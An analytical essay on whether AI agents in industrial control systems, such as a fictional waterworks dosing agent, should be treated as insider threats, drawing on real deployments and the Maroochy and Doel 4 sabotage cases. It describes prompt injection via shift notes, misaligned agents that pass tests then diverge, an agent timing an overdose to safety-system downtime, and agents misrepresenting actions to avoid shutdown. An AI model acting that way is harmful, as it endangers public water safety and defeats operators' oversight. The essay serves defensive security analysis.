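# AI Agents in Industrial Control Systems as Insider Threats

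## Industrial control systems and where AI agents sit in them

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and machines that run physical processes such as water treatment, power generation and chemical production. They are the main kind of operational technology (OT), a wider term for computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Most of their software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Over the past decade, some operators have added software that learns from data, and a few have begun to try AI agents, which use an AI model to interpret a situation, decide what to do and act through tools without a person directing each step.

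An AI agent needs access to a plant's data or equipment to be useful there, and the same access could make it a hazard. One proposal is therefore to treat an embedded agent, one the operator has given standing access to a control system, as an insider. An insider is a party trusted with legitimate access who uses it, or can be led by others to use it, for unauthorised purposes. Security specialists devised the category for employees and contractors. Whether it fits software depends partly on where in the plant the software sits and what it can change.

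### One loop at a waterworks

The example waterworks is a fictional plant that treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour for a town. It disinfects the water with chlorine, normally at a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). An analyser just after the injection point measures the chlorine and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or motors in a repeating cycle. The PLC stores a target value, called a setpoint, which here is 2.0 mg/L. It speeds up the dosing pump if the reading is too low, such as 1.8 mg/L, and slows it down if the reading is too high, such as 2.2 mg/L.

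NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. Control loops run continuously, with cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. Controllers usually calculate the size of each correction using proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds a term for the present error (0.2 mg/L in the example), a term for the error accumulated so far and a term for how fast the error is changing.

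At 2.0 mg/L the pump adds about 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. If someone enters 4.0 instead, it adds about 2 kilograms, and every part of the loop still works as designed. Unless an engineer has programmed a limit, the PLC cannot distinguish a dangerous setpoint from a sensible one.

Operators use a control room screen to view the loop's readings and alarms and to change the setpoint. A supervisory server passes the new value to the PLC. A database called the historian stores past readings. Engineers can rewrite the PLC's program from their own workstation. A safety instrumented system is separate from all of these. It has its own sensor, logic and switch, and it stops the dosing pump when chlorine passes a fixed limit.

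Engineers usually describe the layout of an industrial plant with the Purdue model, which divides the plant's network into levels, from field devices (level 0) to business systems (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

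| Purdue level | At the example waterworks | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | Dosing PLC | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen, supervisory server | Models that give early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, the agent's server | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
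| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, email, purchasing | Agents and language models for business processes, analysis of plant data |

Agents appear by name only in the bottom row. CISA describes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as typical of the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agent at the example waterworks sits lower, at level 3, and sends setpoints down to level 2. This arrangement is outside the pattern the agencies considered typical at the end of 2025.

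### What makes software an agent

Plants have long contained software that acts without human approval. The dosing PLC does so in every cycle, by fixed logic. Conventional optimisers also adjust setpoints automatically. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes advanced process control as a mathematical model that predicts how a process will respond and feeds setpoints to PID loops in real time. Changing setpoints automatically is therefore not enough to make software an agent. Other predictive models may only output a number, such as tomorrow's chlorine demand, for a person or another program to use.

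The difference is how much information an agent can take in and how many ways it can respond. Suppose the agent at the waterworks reads the analyser's trend, last week's laboratory results and a shift note about a filter that is out of service. It concludes that the water will use up more chlorine, looks up the plant's procedure and enters a setpoint of 2.2 mg/L. No engineer wrote a rule connecting the shift note to that setpoint. This flexibility is the reason to install an agent, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

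In reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, "agent" also means whatever does the learning, and vendors of plant control use the word that way. CISA's definition, software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions using AI models, is broad enough to include these programs. But a program that reads a fixed list of sensors and moves a fixed list of valves is better called a "learned controller", because it is much narrower than the agent just described. It reads no text, so nobody can manipulate it with written instructions, and it can use only the tools its designers connected to it.

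### Four degrees of access

What an agent can do to a plant depends less on its intelligence than on its permissions, which come in four degrees:

1. **Reading data.** The agent sees measurements, alarms or records and cannot send anything back to the plant.
2. **Recommending to an operator.** The agent proposes an action, and a person decides whether to carry it out.
3. **Changing setpoints.** The agent enters operating values itself. Some learned controllers skip the setpoint and command valve positions directly, which belongs here too, since it changes the numbers that the control program handles and leaves the program alone.
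4. **Changing control logic.** The agent alters the program in the PLC, including whatever limits and alarms engineers have put in it.

The agent at the example waterworks has setpoint access. It reads the historian, the laboratory results and the staff's notes, and it can enter a new chlorine dose without asking. It cannot rewrite the PLC's program or reach the safety system.

### From advice to control

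Google's data-centre cooling system, which predates the present wave of agents, shows how software moves from recommending to acting. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. Two years later the system was applying the settings itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out, and staff could switch back to conventional control at any time. The energy saving grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later.

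The operators pushed for direct control. They told the developers that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision. An operator who plans to keep an agent in an advisory role permanently should probably expect the same complaint.

Yokogawa's project concerned a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Conventional control had never worked on this column, so staff adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The engineers trained a learned controller on a simulator of the plant and tested its outputs against past and live data. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. After this review period, the controller operated the valves directly. It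 ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a batch that missed its specification. Rule-based limits constrained it throughout, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, reported no model-related problems in that time and a cut of about 40 percent in steam use compared with manual control. Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's own conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, so the account is not independent. Still, four years of continuous production suggests that the controller is more than a demonstration. But this is evidence about a narrow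 controller on one column, and we can infer little from it about an agent that reads shift notes.

### What runs on live processes in 2026

The nearest real counterpart to the example waterworks is in South Korea. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that the national water company, K-water, has put AI in autonomous control of all eight treatment processes at its 43 plants. The models run every one to five minutes and set valve openings, pump schedules and chemical doses. For disinfection, they calculate a new chlorine injection rate from the current rate, the chlorine remaining in the water and the temperature. Operators previously relied on laboratory tests and reference tables, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. The source is a set of company promotional slides, but leaders of the American Water Works Association visited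 the Hwaseong plant in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) also describes AI running its inlet valves and chemical dosing.

K-water's software therefore has the same access and job as the agent in the example, but the methods Shin lists are conventional machine learning, fitted to one to three years of data from each process. K-water's work on language models is at a much earlier stage. Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* reports only an agreement between the two to explore developing a language model together.

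The same holds for the "multiple autonomous control AI agents" at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that they directly control acid gas removal, but they use the reinforcement-learning method used on the Japanese column. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that engineers introduced them in three phases and that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

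Other companies use AI only to advise operators. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, Evonik uses AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to find the settings at which a separation process meets its specification with the least energy. The results appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. The company reported in November 2026 that steam consumption had fallen by about 6 percent in the first applications.

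Control logic is the most sensitive thing an agent could touch, and vendors have kept agents that work on it separate from the running plant. In November 2026, Siemens launched an agent that explains, checks and creates control logic for chemical and pharmaceutical plants. The chemical company BASF was among the first to test it. The agent works in a separate engineering environment, and engineers decide which of its changes go into production, so in practice it only recommends logic. This safeguard depends on how well the engineers review the changes, and they have to keep up with an agent that Siemens markets as saving them time.

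An agent built on language models acts on live research equipment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The equipment is the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator that produces intense light for experiments. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* describes an assistant that takes a physicist's request in ordinary language, finds the relevant signals among more than 230,000, writes the code and interacts with the accelerator's control system. In one experiment, it swept the gap of a magnetic device through 30 points in both directions, with five measurements at each point. The assistant writes a complete plan before it acts, and staff can review it before anything reaches the hardware.

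Many other systems have so far only been announced, and a launch is not evidence that a plant has let the product control anything. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* presents a continually learning optimiser for waterworks, launched in June 2026. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* covers a set of agents, launched that September, that detect faults and help staff resolve them. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a full-scale American trial of machine learning for dosing disinfectant, which was still being planned in August.

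According to these accounts, learned controllers change live industrial processes in 2026, while agents built on language models advise, prepare logic offline or run experiments. The agent at the example waterworks combines the access of the K-water system with the flexibility of the Berkeley assistant, so it is somewhat ahead of documented practice, though perhaps not far. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that some early adopters are exploring agentic AI in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has a good view of the field but also an interest in the warning.

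### Tools that nobody approved

An agent can also arrive without the plant deciding to deploy one. Engineers connect their laptops to control-room displays, maintenance systems and remote-access portals. If an engineer installs an AI assistant, or an update adds one to office software already on the laptop, the assistant runs in the engineer's logged-in session with the same access the engineer has. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion column, makes this argument while granting that most plants have not formally deployed agents. It gives two hypothetical cases. In one, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a slow laptop, and the assistant deletes old files that turn out to be archived production records on a shared drive. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after an update and removes the update on an assistant's advice,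 which restores the connection but reopens the security hole the update had closed.

Such a tool is not an embedded agent, since the operator never granted it any access, but it may well have broader access than one. At the example waterworks, the official agent can change one setpoint, while an assistant on the laptop of the engineer who programs the PLC could have access to the control logic. That assistant would not appear in any inventory of the plant's AI.

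None of these accounts names a public incident that investigators have traced to an embedded agent. This is only weakly reassuring, because few agents have had the access to cause one, and vendors and operators have little reason to disclose failures. Not every failure would be traceable, either. Lee writes that too many industrial organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why after something goes wrong, whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake.

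## What an insider is and whether an AI agent can be one

The agent at the example waterworks has legitimate access to the chlorine setpoint. Whether that makes it an insider depends on the definition. The main definitions disagree on whether an insider has to be a person and whether the harm has to be deliberate.

### Definitions of an insider

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The same phrase appears in definitions from several US standards in NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat*. An employee who mistypes an email address and sends a confidential document to a competitor is therefore an insider threat, as is a saboteur.

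Carnegie Mellon University's insider-threat researchers, whose CERT collection contains more than 3,000 cases, use nearly the same test. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had access to critical assets to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally".

Until May 2023, NPSA, the British authority on personnel security, defined an insider more narrowly, as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It dropped this wording because its research showed that well-meaning staff also cause harm, and because most definitions in the literature were based on access and left out malice.

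Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer stay close to the older British wording in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or who intends to. They argue that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

NIST had already made that replacement for industrial plants. According to NIST's *insider* glossary entry, its 2023 guide to OT security defines an insider as an entity inside the security perimeter that uses its authorisation in a way the grantor did not approve. NIST's general catalogue of security controls still uses "any person". The idea of a non-human insider is older than both documents. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, called an insider a user, "usually a person",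 and allowed a user to be an automated process.

| Definition | Who can be an insider | What makes them one | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Any person | Access or knowledge | Included |
| CERT, in Gardner and colleagues | An individual | Access | Included |
| NPSA, before May 2023 | A person | Exploiting access, or intending to | Left out |
| NPSA, since May 2023 | Any person | Access or knowledge | Included |
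| Martin and Mercer | Any entity | Exploiting access, or intending to | Discussed, but not in the definition |
| NIST, OT guide | An entity | Using access in an unapproved way | Not ruled out |

Not everyone favours the broad definitions. *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training company SANS, observes that most people use the term to mean deliberate harm, which leads to misunderstandings with organisations whose official definition includes accidents. An older American definition for critical infrastructure, which the IADC Lexicon's *Inside(r) Threat* entry traces to a 2008 report, required "intent to cause harm".

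Martin and Mercer do not discuss another effect of replacing "person" with "entity". The change matters little for their own definition, which depends on what the party does with its access. But in CISA's definition, where access alone is enough, it would make the dosing PLC and every networked pump insiders. The word "person" implied the ability to choose. A definition that includes software must therefore explicitly require discretion, meaning the freedom to choose among actions that nobody specified in advance.

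The earlier definition of an insider, a trusted party who misuses legitimate access or can be led to misuse it, therefore fits an embedded agent, provided that a "party" must have some discretion. The definition covers unintentional harm and excludes the pump, which has no discretion.

### The argument and its premises

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make the case for treating AI models as insiders in government agencies and their contractors. They find two elements in the American definitions, authorised access and actions that can do damage, and conclude that a model with both poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Adapted to a plant, with discretion made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

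1. An insider is dangerous because legitimate access comes with discretion over how to use it.
2. An embedded agent has both.
3. The agent's conduct can depart from what the operator authorised.
4. Therefore, safeguards built for insiders apply to embedded agents.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that it leaves out betrayal, which is central to Martin and Mercer's definition. Betrayal seems to require intent, and intent seems to be what makes insiders a special problem. Harm done without intent is an accident, and plants already have procedures for accidents.

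Many safeguards work regardless of intent. Suppose the chlorine setpoint at the waterworks goes from 2.0 to 4.0 mg/L. The new value may have come from an angry operator, a tired operator who misread a form, or an agent that misinterpreted a shift note. In each case, the pump adds 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour, and a limit in the PLC stops it.

Intent does matter for other insider-threat practices. Of the 22 practices that Gardner and colleagues recommend, about six depend on human psychology, including watching for disruptive behaviour from hiring onwards, reducing stress and offering positive incentives. At least eight apply to software with little adjustment, such as account management, control of privileged users, monitoring, separation of duties and change control. The conclusion therefore holds for much of insider practice, but not for the part that tries to keep people loyal.

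A sceptic can object to premise 2 by citing the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In it, six agencies from five countries describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage them within existing cyber security frameworks. On this view, an agent has permissions like any other program, and describing it as having discretion adds nothing.

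But the agencies were writing about which framework should cover AI, and in the same document they warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. An IT system can have discretion, as the waterworks agent did when it raised the dose because of a shift note. The objection is still useful in practice, because a plant that already manages accounts and permissions well should extend that system to its agents rather than set up a separate programme for "AI insiders".

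Premise 3 is a claim about how agents behave. An agent can depart from its authorisation in three ways. In a compromised agent, an attacker has taken over the credentials, code, model or tools. A manipulated agent is intact, but something it reads leads it to do harm. A misaligned agent pursues its goal in ways the operator did not intend or authorise, with no attacker behind it.

The evidence for misalignment is the most disputed. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to weaken oversight of their work. They also acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment, and they cite only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Martin and Mercer mention only one real-life example, a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots, which has little relevance to a waterworks.

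*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for misaligned agents, which it compares to employees who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. It claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, because the agent by definition behaves correctly under test and diverges only afterwards. This follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that such agents exist or are common. Nor is it a reason to skip testing, which may still catch faults that are less well hidden.

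Premise 3 holds because it requires only one of the three routes. An attacker can steal an agent's credentials whatever the agent's goals are, so an operator can accept the premise without taking a position on misalignment.

The conclusion that the risks from human insiders and AI agents are "functionally indistinguishable" seems too strong to me if "functionally" covers more than the damage. A human and an agent with the same access can do the same harm, but they go wrong for different reasons and with different warning signs.

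Pistillo and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that most insider programmes refer only to "a person" and so do not cover AI models.

CISA's programme still has this gap. The agency revised its insider guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who want the guide to cover more. One of them, Rex Booth of SailPoint, would count AI agents and machine accounts as insiders. SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, so it would gain from the wider definition.

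### An insider or an unreliable component

Safety engineers assume that a part they do not trust will fail, work out which of its commands could endanger the process (for example, through hazard analysis of unsafe control actions), and put an independent safeguard behind it. This approach is a serious alternative to the insider view because it makes no assumptions about motive. It is probably sufficient for designing the safety instrumented system, which has to stop the pump at the chlorine limit whatever the reason for the high dose.

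The two views lead to different estimates of risk because an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose the safety system at the waterworks is out of service for testing 1 percent of the time, about 88 hours a year, and staff record each test in the shift notes. If a faulty component doubles the dose at a random moment, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the safety system is off. But an attacker who controls the agent, which reads the shift notes, could double the dose during those 88 hours, when the safety system would offer no protection. Engineers who multiplied the probability of a doubled dose by the probability that the safety system is off would have underestimated the risk a hundredfold.

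Engineers usually look for coinciding failures that have a physical cause, such as a shared power supply. The insider view adds the possibility that a component fails when the plant is weakest because it, or someone directing it, knows when that is. Engineers can account for this without a theory of the agent's motives by treating it as an unreliable component whose failures may not be random. They should then consider what the agent can read as well as what it can change, because it could learn from what it reads when the plant is weakest.

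### Who answers for the harm

Calling software an insider may also obscure the responsibility of the people behind it. A court can convict an employee but not an AI agent. If a newspaper reports that a "rogue insider" added too much of a chemical to a town's water, the operator who gave the agent access and the vendor who supplied the model both start to look like victims.

Some of the vocabulary encourages this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares a misbehaving model to a trusted employee who suddenly begins to work against the company's objectives. The comparison leaves out whoever gave the model its access.

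Insider management puts most of its duties on the organisation, which has to know its critical assets, limit access to them and withdraw access when it is no longer needed. An operator who classes an agent as an insider takes on those duties. Contractors are a useful precedent because CISA lists them as a source of insider threat, yet the company that let them in still has some responsibility. The label should determine which controls apply and leave liability to contracts and courts.

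The CERT collection, the main body of evidence on insiders, consists of cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. It would exclude an incident caused by an agent alone, because a court cannot convict an agent or find it liable.

### Malware, sensors, accounts and confused deputies

Several other things inside a control system can do harm, and an insider differs from each of them.

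Malware is software that someone deliberately puts into a system to do damage, without the consent of plant management. An AI agent differs because management chose to install it and gave it permissions. The distinction can be less clear after an attack, since a compromised agent may run an attacker's code, but that code abuses access that management granted.

A faulty sensor is trusted in the sense that the PLC acts on its readings. If the chlorine analyser reads 1.0 mg/L when the true figure is 2.0, the PLC speeds up the pump and overdoses the water. But the sensor has no discretion. It cannot respond to a shift note or try another route when a limit blocks the first.

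A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. The waterworks agent uses one to send setpoints. The account sets which actions are permitted, and the program using it determines which of those to take. With conventional software this distinction hardly mattered, because anyone who knew the program could roughly predict what it would do with the account. Plant staff can't count on predicting an agent's actions in the same way, even though its account looks the same in the plant's records.

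The closest related concept is the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which described a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer-services company Tymshare. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler had permission to write to the company's billing file, but customers did not. When a customer named the billing file as the destination, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data. The compiler held authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's when it should have used the customer's.

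*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the idea to language models. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and the centre regards it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to carry out each request with the permissions of whoever made it. The compiler, for example, would have opened the debugging file with the customer's permissions. The Record, a security news site, reports that the traditional fixes do not work for language models, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. At the waterworks, a contractor who can write maintenance notes but cannot change the dose directly might be able to change it through the agent.

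"Confused deputy" is arguably the better term for a manipulated agent, because it describes the fault precisely. It does not fit a misaligned agent, because nobody else is using that agent's authority. "Insider" is less precise but covers both kinds of agent.

### Four test cases

A thermostat in the control room turns a heater on at 18°C and off at 20°C. It has access to the heater but no discretion, so it is not an insider. If the room reaches 40°C because someone changed the settings, plant staff should look for that person.

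A conventional optimiser that adjusts the chlorine setpoint has the same write access as the agent. But it uses a fixed list of inputs and a mathematical model that engineers can inspect, so they can determine its range of actions in advance. It has so little discretion that treating it as an insider adds almost nothing to ordinary testing and limits. A learned controller, like the one on the ENEOS column, is harder to classify, because nobody wrote its rules but it can only move the valves its designers connected. The definition is imprecise here, and I doubt a more precise one would be more useful.

 

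Suppose the waterworks removes the agent's write access, but the operators enter every dose it recommends. The agent officially has read-only access, but in practice it sets the dose through the operators, so it should count as an insider. A perfect acceptance rate alone does not prove that an agent has this control, because an operator who accepts 500 out of 500 recommendations may have checked each one and found it sound. The plant could test this by including a few wrong recommendations in a drill and seeing whether the operator rejects them.

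The AI assistant on an engineer's laptop is the reverse case. It has discretion and, through the engineer's session, potentially broad access, but the plant never decided to trust it. Shirey's glossary uses the term "subject" for a process like this, which represents someone and runs with that person's privileges. Strictly, the engineer is the insider and the assistant is an extension of the engineer. The plant should still apply insider controls to the assistant, because its mistakes will affect the same equipment and the logs will show the engineer's name. The plant first needs to find out that the assistant exists, and then either approve it with its own permissions or block it.

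### How an AI insider differs from a human one

One difference Martin and Mercer identify is that most AI systems have little ability to act on physical objects without an intermediary, such as an infrastructure control system. This should not reassure plant operators, because an embedded agent already has access to such a system. Most of the remaining differences make the agent harder to manage.

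One is speed. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts agents, which can act under valid credentials for long periods, with human insiders, whose attention is limited. At the waterworks, the agent's speed affects supervision more than water chemistry. A setpoint of 4.0 mg/L overdoses about 83 cubic metres of water in ten minutes, whether a person or an agent entered it. But if the agent changes the dose every minute and an operator needs two minutes to check each change, the backlog of unchecked changes grows by 30 every hour.

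A vendor can also install the same agent at many sites. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that agents combine "the hard parts of both" kinds of threat, with the broad access of an insider and the scale of an outside attacker. Suppose a utility has 43 plants, the number that K-water runs, and whoever controls the dosing at each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. With independent human operators, the utility should expect a failure at one plant about every 23 years, and would practically never see all 43 fail together. With identical agents that all fail on the same input, the average number of failures is the same, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every plant fails at once. One advantage of identical agents is that the utility can test one copy thousands of times before installing the rest, which it cannot do with an employee.

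Test results and good records also become outdated sooner for an agent than for a person, because people rarely change overnight. When a vendor updates the model, the plant may have a different decision-maker with the same name and credentials and a good record that its predecessor earned. Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before trusting someone, such as vetting, and measures taken afterwards, such as monitoring. An agent needs to be vetted again after each update.

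Finally, an agent has no job, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it as it deters many employees. Threatening to switch it off may even be counterproductive, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. An agent also does not show the resentment over a missed promotion or a dismissal that CISA describes in malicious employees, and Martin and Mercer think the early signs of trouble are even harder to recognise in AI systems than in people. However, a plant can record everything an agent reads and does, and withdraw all of its access within seconds, which it cannot do with its staff.

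## What is known about human insiders in industry

Operators rarely publicise sabotage by their own staff or contractors, so the best evidence comes from the few cases that reached a court or a parliament. Records from two of these cases, at a sewage system in Australia and a nuclear reactor in Belgium, describe what access the saboteur used, what others noticed and which safeguard was missing.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

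Maroochy Shire, about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A small computer at each one ran the pumps and exchanged commands and alarms with a central computer by radio. Vitek Boden was site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the system, for about two years until he resigned in December 1999. He asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January 2000.

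According to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, which draws on court records, the faults began on 9 February 2000. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Staff first blamed the installation and reinstalled all the software, but settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

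A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager recorded the radio traffic and traced the corrupt messages to station 14. He inspected the station, found nothing wrong and changed its identification number to 3, so that any further message from station 14 had to be false. On 16 March, false messages arrived under the number 14. Yager blocked them briefly but then lost his own connection to the network for a while, and the intruder switched to another number.

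By 23 April the police had Boden under surveillance. That evening, someone using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four stations. At about 10 pm the police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a radio tuned to the system's frequencies and a pumping-station computer set to number 4. The faults ended with his arrest, almost eleven weeks after they began. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage had spilled into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds.

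Boden had no legitimate access by then. He had a computer and a radio belonging to Hunter Watertech, the company's configuration software and detailed knowledge of the system. This was enough because the network accepted commands from any device that gave a valid station number. The main missing safeguard was authentication, which checks that a command comes from the device it names. Abrams and Weiss also found no sign that the council's contract set security requirements for the contractor's staff, and the system kept too few records to distinguish an attack from a fault. Boden never worked for the council, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) classes the case as an insider attack.

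A jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss report that his appeal failed, but the court record at Queensland Judgments shows that in May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of the convictions and left the sentence unchanged. The issue was whether the evidence supported the verdicts, so prosecutors apparently could not tie every intrusion to Boden, even with Yager's recordings and the seized laptop.

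### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in northern Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the oil that lubricates the steam turbine. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The plant shut down automatically, but too late to save the turbine. The reactor was undamaged but stayed offline for four and a half months, and the Belgian broadcaster BRF puts the cost of repairs and lost production at almost 140 million euros.

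Staff noticed the leak within minutes. Jan Bens, the head of Belgium's nuclear regulator, told a parliamentary committee that the oil-level alarm had worked properly, but the drain was so large that a lot of oil had already gone when the alarm sounded (Dierick (2015), *État des lieux de la sécurité des centrales nucléaires belges*). The saboteur had left the sign on the valve showing "closed", so it didn't help staff.

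Staff also recognised the sabotage much sooner than at Maroochy. Inspectors found the valve undamaged, and the regulator soon suspected a deliberate act (World Nuclear News, *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*). By mid-August the plant's owner, Electrabel, had confirmed that the manipulation was intentional and said that no outsiders had entered the plant (Power Engineering, *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage*, 2014).

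Investigators never established who did it. Galindo reports in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* that prosecutors concluded the culprit must have been an employee or subcontractor with access to the technical zone. One member of parliament said about 60 people had access. BRF reports that the plant had not matched access badges closely to individual jobs and had too few cameras in the area, which left too many possible suspects. The authorities closed the file in 2022.

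The saboteur did not need a second person's agreement. The plant already required two people for some sensitive operations, and the regulator extended this rule to all of them after the sabotage. It also ordered more cameras, a new badge system and extra checks that safety equipment was correctly set up (World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward*). Vetting had not prevented the sabotage. Belgium's security authority screens nuclear workers every five years, and Bens acknowledged that this cannot catch someone who becomes a threat between two checks.

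The committee disagreed about whether the reactor should restart with the culprit still unknown. Jean-Marc Nollet, an opposition member, argued that the plant could not be as safe as possible until investigators had identified the person. Bens replied that finding the culprit was the prosecutors' job and that his own was to prevent anyone from repeating the sabotage. Bens's position is more useful for AI agents, because after an incident a plant may have to decide whether to restart without being able to establish why an agent acted as it did.

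It is less clear whether the plant missed earlier warnings. According to BRF, a 2024 book by the energy expert Alex Polfliet describes two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before. Bens had told the committee that a review of earlier unexplained events had so far found nothing worrying.

### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008, revised 2020) lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access to areas, equipment, computer systems or information; authority to carry out operations or direct other people; and knowledge of the plant, its processes and its protective measures. The guide is about people at nuclear sites, but the three attributes also apply to the agent at the example waterworks.

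| Attribute | Boden at Maroochy | The saboteur at Doel 4 | The agent at the example waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None that was legitimate; a radio and a station computer | Entry to the technical zone | Reads past measurements, laboratory results and staff notes; writes one setpoint |
| Authority | None after he resigned | No instruction to open the valve | May change the chlorine dose without asking |
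| Knowledge | About two years as site supervisor | Which valve to open and how to disguise it | Plant procedures, shift notes and general knowledge from training |

**Access.** A short list of permissions is not reassuring by itself. The agent can change only one value, far less than Boden could, but the saboteur at Doel needed only one valve. The plant's operators have to work out the most harm that each permission would allow.

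The agent has no authority to give orders, but staff may act on what it tells them. Suppose the waterworks lets it post messages, and it wrongly reports that the chlorine analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high. A technician recalibrates the analyser, which now shows 1.5 mg/L when the true level is 2.0. The PLC speeds up the dosing pump until the display returns to 2.0, and the water then contains 2.5 mg/L. A limit on the setpoint would not have prevented this, because the agent raised the dose without changing the setpoint.

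**Knowledge** was the attribute Boden kept when he lost the other two. Witnesses at his trial said the intruder knew more about the system than even the council's technical staff were likely to know. Plant managers can control what an agent learns about the site by limiting what it reads, but they cannot remove what it learned in training about chlorination or PLCs. The vendor may also keep copies of plant documents after the plant stops using the agent.

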